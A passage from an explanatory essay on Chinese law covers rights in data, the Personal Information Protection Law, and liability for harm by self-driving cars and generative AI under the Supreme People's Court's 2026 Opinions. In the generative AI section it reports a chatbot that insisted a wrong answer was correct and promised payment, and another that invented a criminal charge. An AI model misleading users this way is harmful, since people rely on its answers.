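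*数据产品确权的体系批判* (2024), a critique of proposals for rights in data products, denies that there is any gap to fill. It argues that intellectual property law deliberately leaves some data unprotected so that everyone can build on it, and that a new right would take knowledge out of the public domain. Long can point to the EU, which since 1996 has given database makers a fifteen-year right if they invest substantially, even when the database is not original. But in a case about British horse-racing data, the European Court of Justice held that only money spent on collecting and checking existing data counts, not money spent on creating data. Long calls the European right a limited first attempt and accepts that it is not companies' first choice for protecting big data, even in the EU. Long's argument needs evidence that companies invest more where such a right exists, and the 2018 article provides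 none.

Ran Gaoran, a researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, objects to exclusivity itself. In *财产制度的演化与博弈* (2026), an article on how property systems evolve, Ran observes that many people can use the same data at once, that its value depends on scale and that several parties usually create this value. Ran would therefore replace a single owner's exclusive right with rights of use that a group of stakeholders holds and that change as the data does. For the running map, the company, the runners and the city might each have some right of use.

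Long's model may differ little from Ran's in practice once all of Long's limits apply. The difference matters most when nobody has foreseen a particular use of the data. Long's scheme then lets the company refuse, while Ran's requires someone to decide who may use the data. Ran's scheme is more flexible, but an investor cannot know the decision in advance.

Long also has supporters. Cheng Xiao of Tsinghua University argues in *On Enterprise Data Rights Theory* (2024) that existing law only partly protects company data and that companies should have a new type of property right. Liu Wenjie would give the producer of data one general right, centred on control over who can access it. Xiong and He respond to an older objection, that company rights would sacrifice personal information. They argue that this danger has largely passed since the Personal Information Protection Law, because a company's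 property right presupposes respect for people's existing rights. On fairness, they argue that one person's data is worth little, and that if people deserve a share of the profits, it should come through taxes.

### The December 2022 data policy

By 2023 the idea that people and companies should each have rights in data had powerful supporters. Wang Liming proposed a two-level structure in which the law respects the prior interests of those the data comes from and confirms the property interests of those who process it. This is close to Long's two stages, except that Long explicitly gives users a property right as well. Zhang Xinbao disagrees with Long on that point in *产权结构性分置下的数据权利配置* (2023), an article on allocating rights in data. Under Zhang's scheme, people keep only a personality interest in their information, and the property interest goes to the processor that has worked on it.

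The December 2022 "Data Twenty" policy also recognises both the company and the person the data describes. It requires consent or another legal basis for using data, and it would let people obtain or transfer copies of data they helped to generate, which Long's scheme does not. According to the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the policy makes national data security and the protection of personal information preconditions for everything else, much as Long puts security first.

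For companies, the policy separates the rights to hold data resources, to process and use data, and to market data products. Long's scheme also has an operating right, but there it means permission to be in the business. The larger difference is that the policy has no equivalent of Long's asset right, which would give one company exclusive control. Jie Huang's *A System Without Ownership* describes the avoidance of ownership as deliberate. Shen Weixing's *论数据来源者与数据处理者的权利义务关系* (2025), an article on relations between data sources and processors, develops the policy into a system of "parallel holding", in which several parties can hold rights in the same data at once.

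Officials have since concentrated on registration. China IPR's *Data as Intellectual Property* (2026) describes three systems that grew out of the policy. The intellectual property office registers data as intellectual property, the National Data Administration promotes a broader register of data property rights, and the Ministry of Finance oversees how companies enter data in their accounts. National guidelines on registration, open for comment until April 2026, did not propose a new right that a company could enforce. The National Law Review suggests that a certificate might still help a company value its data as an asset or borrow against it. A certificate does little, however, to stop the outsider Long was worried about in 2018.

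The legislature has dealt with such outsiders through competition law. Since October 2025 the revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law has prohibited businesses from using fraud, coercion or circumvention of technical protections to obtain data that another business lawfully holds. The company with the running map can now rely on a specific rule instead of the general clause. As Yu would prefer, the rule protects the map against certain kinds of conduct without making it the company's property.

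### The Personal Information Protection Law

Protection for individuals has gone further. The Standing Committee adopted the Personal Information Protection Law on 20 August 2021, and it took effect on 1 November. Under Article 1, the law is meant both to protect personal information rights and to promote "reasonable use", so legislators wanted a balance here as well.

Long wrote about the law within weeks of its adoption and called it the "basic law" of its field. In the abstract, Long emphasises its protective function, pointing to fuller rules on particular kinds of conduct and to new outside pressure from active supervision and strict special liability. In 2018, Long's main worry had been that the law at the time neglected companies. The two positions are compatible because the company's right in Long's scheme depends on respect for the user's right.

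The term "basic law" describes the Personal Information Protection Law's function more than its formal rank. China's constitution reserves basic laws for the full National People's Congress, which passed the Civil Code, but the Standing Committee passed this law. Wang Liming and Ding Xiaodong (2021), in *论《个人信息保护法》的亮点、特色与适用*, an article on the law's main features, treat the Civil Code as its foundation and want courts to apply the two together. Wang Qinghua (2022), in *个人信息权的体系化解释*, an article on personal information rights as a system, agrees with Long that it is a basic law but considers it mainly public law, which governs the state's duties and powers. A private law reading encourages people to enforce their rights by suing the company themselves, while a public law reading relies more on regulators.

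The law also regulates decisions that algorithms make about individuals. In 2018 Long had called for rules on disclosing and supervising algorithms, and the new law partly met that demand. China Justice Observer's *How Does China Address Platform Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-Making?* (2021) says that platforms must assess an algorithm's impact in advance and are liable for the results. Article 24 requires decisions to be transparent and fair. Article 73 defines "automated decision-making" as using a computer program to analyse details such as a person's habits, interests, finances, health or credit and then make a decision, although Wang Xixin writes in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison* that the law leaves the term undefined.

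The woman whom the hiring software marked down for a gap in her employment could therefore ask the company for an explanation if the decision had a major effect on her interests, as losing a job arguably does. She could also refuse a decision made solely by automated means. Much of what the social side of an AI law might give her has been in force since 2021. The word "solely" weakens the right to refuse, because the company could have a recruiter approve each ranking after a two-second glance and then argue that a person had made the decision.

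## Who should answer for harm done by intelligent machines and generative AI?

People injured by a machine or defamed by a chatbot usually want compensation, but Long's views on who should pay are much harder to establish than Long's views on data. Long's *我国智能制造的法律挑战与基本对策研究* discusses the legal challenges of smart manufacturing, in which factory machines exchange data and adjust their own work. But no known work by Long proposes a liability rule for smart factories, self-driving cars, AI systems as possible legal persons or AI under the tort rules of the Civil Code, though one may exist. In the 2019 abstract, Long calls for social norms on the use of AI without saying who should compensate whom.

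Other scholars have been more specific, and since September 2026 so has China's highest court.

### Fault as the general rule

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published the Opinions, 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes. According to the court's announcement, the drafters relied on existing laws such as the Civil Code because China had no AI statute. Sarah Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, explains that the Opinions are judicial policy and create no new law, but carry great weight with judges in practice.

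Under the Opinions, courts apply the Civil Code's general rule of fault by default to harm involving AI. In assessing fault, judges should consider how autonomous, transparent and dangerous the system was, what the defendant did to prevent harm, and whether the defendant could foresee and control the risk. Sarah Zhao reports that the court chose this default out of concern that heavier liability could discourage innovation while the industry is young. Stricter liability applies only where a statute provides for it, as for defective products.

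*Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* defends the same default. Wu distinguishes legal risk from mere danger and argues that calling an activity "high-risk" is not enough to justify liability without fault. A fault rule also lets a court examine what each party did, but this is an advantage only if the court can find out. A victim who has never seen the inside of the system may be unable to show that its maker skipped a test.

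### A car, a pedestrian and a software update

In a hypothetical case, a car driving itself through a city hits a pedestrian who is crossing on a green light. The night before, the manufacturer had sent the car an update to its object-recognition software, which a supplier had written. The pedestrian's losses come to 900,000 yuan.

The court's researchers published a commentary alongside the Opinions. They want courts to keep using the existing rules until a special law exists, according to *读懂最高法新规*, An Ranran's (2026) explainer for the business outlet Yicai. A court first applies traffic law to divide responsibility between the parties to the accident. It then looks at the cause to decide who on each side ultimately pays.

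The car's compulsory insurer pays the pedestrian up to 200,000 yuan, any commercial insurance comes next, and what the Road Traffic Safety Law calls the "motor vehicle side" owes the rest. Because she did nothing wrong, she doesn't have to prove that anyone on that side was careless. If she had run out against a red light and the vehicle side had been blameless, it would have owed her at most a tenth of that remainder. The legislature wrote these rules for cars with drivers, and they do not identify the vehicle side when nobody is driving. The owner is the obvious candidate, but an owner who merely sat in the car while it drove will then want the manufacturer to pay.

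The manufacturer is liable without fault if a defect in the car caused the injury. Under the Product Quality Law, a product is defective if it is unreasonably dangerous or fails a safety standard that applies to it. The pedestrian would have to show that the updated software was unreasonably dangerous, without access to the software or the tests. One missed pedestrian does not prove this, because even a very good system will sometimes miss one. She would also have to show that the car would have stopped in time without the defect. If the manufacturer has since sent out another update, the version in use when she was hit may no longer be running on any car.

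Chinese law also allows a producer to escape liability by proving that the defect did not exist when the product went into circulation. If a manufacturer sells a car and introduces a defect through a software update two years later, a literal reading of this defence could protect it from liability for its own update. A court might avoid this by treating the update as a new product, but the statute does not require it to.

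Zheng Zhifeng (2024), in *人工智能产品责任的立法更新*, an article on updating product liability for AI, addresses most of these difficulties. Zheng, a civil law scholar at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, would have courts consider updates and the system's own learning when deciding whether a product is defective and when applying the defence about later defects. Zheng would also introduce a presumption of causation, so the manufacturer might have to show that the update did not cause the accident. Another existing defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered given the science of the time. Zheng would restrict this defence according to how risky the system is, and would require producers to monitor the system's performance after sale. This requirement suits software, since a company that can update a car overnight can also monitor the results.

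The Opinions make evidence easier to obtain but do not shift the burden of proof. A court may require whoever controls the vehicle's data, such as the manufacturer, to hand over complete and genuine records of the event. Ji Xuehong, who directs a research centre on the car industry at North China University of Technology, had argued in an earlier interview that the party with more information should bear more of the burden. Liu Xi (2026) quotes the interview in *“临危甩锅”成历史*, a report for National Business Daily. The vehicle's records may show that the car detected the pedestrian half a second before impact, but the court needs test results or an expert to determine whether a reasonably safe car would have detected her sooner.

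Long's reluctance in 2018 to force companies to share self-driving data concerned building better cars, not evidence in a lawsuit.

The software supplier is the hardest for the pedestrian to sue. It sold her nothing, and it is uncertain whether software delivered over the internet counts as a product in its own right. Zheng argues that a product need not be tangible. The 2020 article on AI harm and tort law proposes letting her sue the designer and adding ethical norms to the test for defects, to guard against machines that harm people "deliberately". She would need these reforms if the manufacturer had gone bankrupt, but she has little need of them if it can pay, because she can claim from the manufacturer and leave it to recover the money from its supplier.

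Long's 2019 abstract would not change the result at any of these steps. The social aim is a reason to compensate the pedestrian in full, while the economic aim is a reason not to make manufacturers pay for every accident.

### If the car only assists its driver

Most cars with such software still need a driver who watches the road. If the owner in the example was supposed to be driving but was reading messages, the Opinions allow the pedestrian to sue both the owner and the manufacturer. Under Article 1172 of the Civil Code, each pays a share based on their part in the harm, or an equal share if the court cannot determine their parts. If insurance has paid 200,000 yuan and the court holds the owner responsible for 60 per cent of the remaining 700,000, the owner owes 420,000 and the manufacturer 280,000.

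The court's researchers say this helps victims most when the driver cannot pay and the insurance is too small. The pedestrian does get 280,000 yuan that she might not otherwise have received. But if the owner has no money, she cannot collect the remaining 420,000 yuan from the manufacturer, since each defendant owes only its own share.

The Opinions contain no such rule for self-driving cars. Zhang Li, dean of the law school at China University of Political Science and Law, told An that this was mainly because these cars have no driver. Zhang Li did not rule out that the people inside might have a duty to supervise the car, but thought there was too little experience to decide, since hardly any self-driving cars were on the road outside trials and demonstrations.

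The distinction between the two kinds of car is therefore important, and the handover of control from system to driver can easily lead to disputes. Liu Xi describes accidents in which the assistance system switched itself off a second before the collision, leaving the driver formally in control. The Opinions should make it harder for a manufacturer to avoid liability on that ground, because a driver's fault no longer excuses a defect. A mandatory national standard for driver-assistance systems takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give courts a more definite basis for judging defects.

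The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law makes the same distinction. Its proposed penalties for manufacturers and importers would apply only while the car was driving itself, and the authorities would otherwise treat it as an ordinary car. However, a fine on the manufacturer does not cover an injured pedestrian's medical costs.

In criminal law, drivers remain fully responsible for safe driving after they turn on driver assistance, under guiding cases the Supreme People's Court issued in February 2026, as Xinhua reported in *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026). In one case, a drunk man surnamed Wang fitted a device that defeats the system's checks on the driver and lay asleep in the passenger seat while the car drove for 20 minutes. He was sentenced to a month and a half of detention and fined 4,000 yuan. The civil rules in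 the Opinions are compatible with this, because if Wang's car had injured someone partly because of a defect, the manufacturer could still have owed the victim part of the compensation.

### Could the AI system itself be liable?

Shi Guanbin (2019), a civil law professor at Hainan University, considers in *人工智能民事主体资格论* making the AI system a legal person, able to own property and owe debts. Shi finds no obstacle in legal theory or ethics. The practical difficulty is that a machine has no money. Shi's solution is compulsory insurance, which would fund the machine much as shareholders' capital funds a company. A pedestrian injured by a self-driving car would then claim against the car, and its insurance fund would pay.

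A company is a legal person, but people make its decisions and receive its profits, so making it pay gives them a reason to be careful. Taking money from a car's insurance fund gives the car no such reason, which weakens the comparison between the two. Higher premiums would give the owner or manufacturer a reason to be careful, but insurers could charge those premiums without making the car a legal person. China's compulsory motor insurance already pays victims without treating the car as a defendant. Personhood might even help manufacturers, if the law let them name the machine as the responsible party once its fund ran out.

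Shi does not press for immediate change. Shi thinks existing law can still handle the problems, and that whether to go further depends on what serves human interests. Chinese courts have meanwhile taken the opposite approach. The Opinions place responsibility on the people and companies that develop, provide or use an AI system, and a judge has already faced the question in a case about a chatbot's promise.

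### Generative AI

In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about university admissions and got a wrong campus address. The chatbot said its answer was correct, promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken and invited the user to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there and lost in January 2026. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, reports that the court refused to treat the promise as the provider's own, because AI is not a legal subject and cannot act as anyone's agent. The court also classed generative AI as a service, to which strict product liability does not apply. The user therefore had to show that the provider was at fault, and a wrong answer alone did not prove fault.

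Courts can decide what a careful provider does by looking to the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to models a company uses only internally. Providers must train on data from lawful sources and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must label generated images and video, protect what users type in, and handle complaints. When they find illegal content, they must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and file their algorithms.

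The Measures require steps to make output more accurate and reliable, but they do not guarantee a correct answer or give an injured user a separate right to damages. *论生成式人工智能的法律风险与治理路径*, an article on the legal risks of generative AI, accepts the Measures as a basic framework but criticizes some of their provisions and methods. It proposes continuous feedback on a model's output, borrowing from "constitutional AI", a technique in which developers train a model to evaluate its own answers against written principles.

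No article, interview or talk by Long on generative AI since the release of ChatGPT has come to light.

Zheng disagrees in part with the Hangzhou court's classification, and thinks the information an AI system produces can sometimes be a product. Zheng would separate products from services type by type. The choice matters if a chatbot tells a patient to take twice the safe dose of a medicine. If the answer is part of a service, the patient must show that the provider was careless, perhaps because it gave no warning or ignored earlier reports of the same mistake. If it is a product, the patient must show a defect, and the provider cannot avoid liability by showing that it was careful. The court's approach is reasonable when a chatbot gives a wrong address, since no provider can yet prevent every error. It is harder to defend for a service sold to give medical advice, because users have good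 reason to rely on the answer.

The Opinions adapt an older rule for online platforms to false or degrading statements about people. A provider may be liable for the harm if it receives proper notice that its system is producing such content and fails to act promptly. A user who deliberately writes prompts to obtain such content may also be liable. According to People's Court Daily (2026), in *技术不是“免责牌”*, the drafters saw a close similarity between harm by generative AI and older kinds of online harm. The similarity is limited, because a forum can delete a defamatory post, but a chatbot may make the same accusation to a thousand people in different words, and the person accused may never see any of them. Before the Opinions, courts had ruled for the provider in the Hangzhou case but against another provider whose system invented a criminal charge.

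The rules on digital imitation are firmer. Anyone who uses AI to make a recognisable digital double of a person without consent, and then uses or publishes it, infringes that person's rights. So does anyone who trains a system on someone's voice to produce a recognisable copy. Close relatives can sue over an unauthorised double of someone who has died, according to Hangzhou Net's *事关辅助驾驶，最高法最新明确* (2026). The Opinions also explain how victims can get an injunction, which is often more useful than damages while a fake video is still spreading.

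A provider can also be liable for what its users make. In cases over Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, Chinese courts found that platforms had contributed to copyright infringement by letting users upload pictures of the character and train models that produced lookalikes. Liang infers from the cases that courts will expect more care from a provider the more control it has and the more it profits.

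Robots that run on generative models will test the division between products and services. A warehouse robot is plainly a product, but the model that interprets its instructions may be a service that another company provides online and changes every month. *Chinese judge addresses legal questions as embodied AI industry booms* (Li, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Wang Jiangqiao, a judicial official at the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, outlined "layered liability" for harm caused by AI-powered robots. If such a robot misreads an instruction and crushes a worker's foot, the robot's maker could be liable without fault, and the model's provider only for carelessness. The maker would then have good reason to argue that the hardware worked perfectly and the mistake was in the model.
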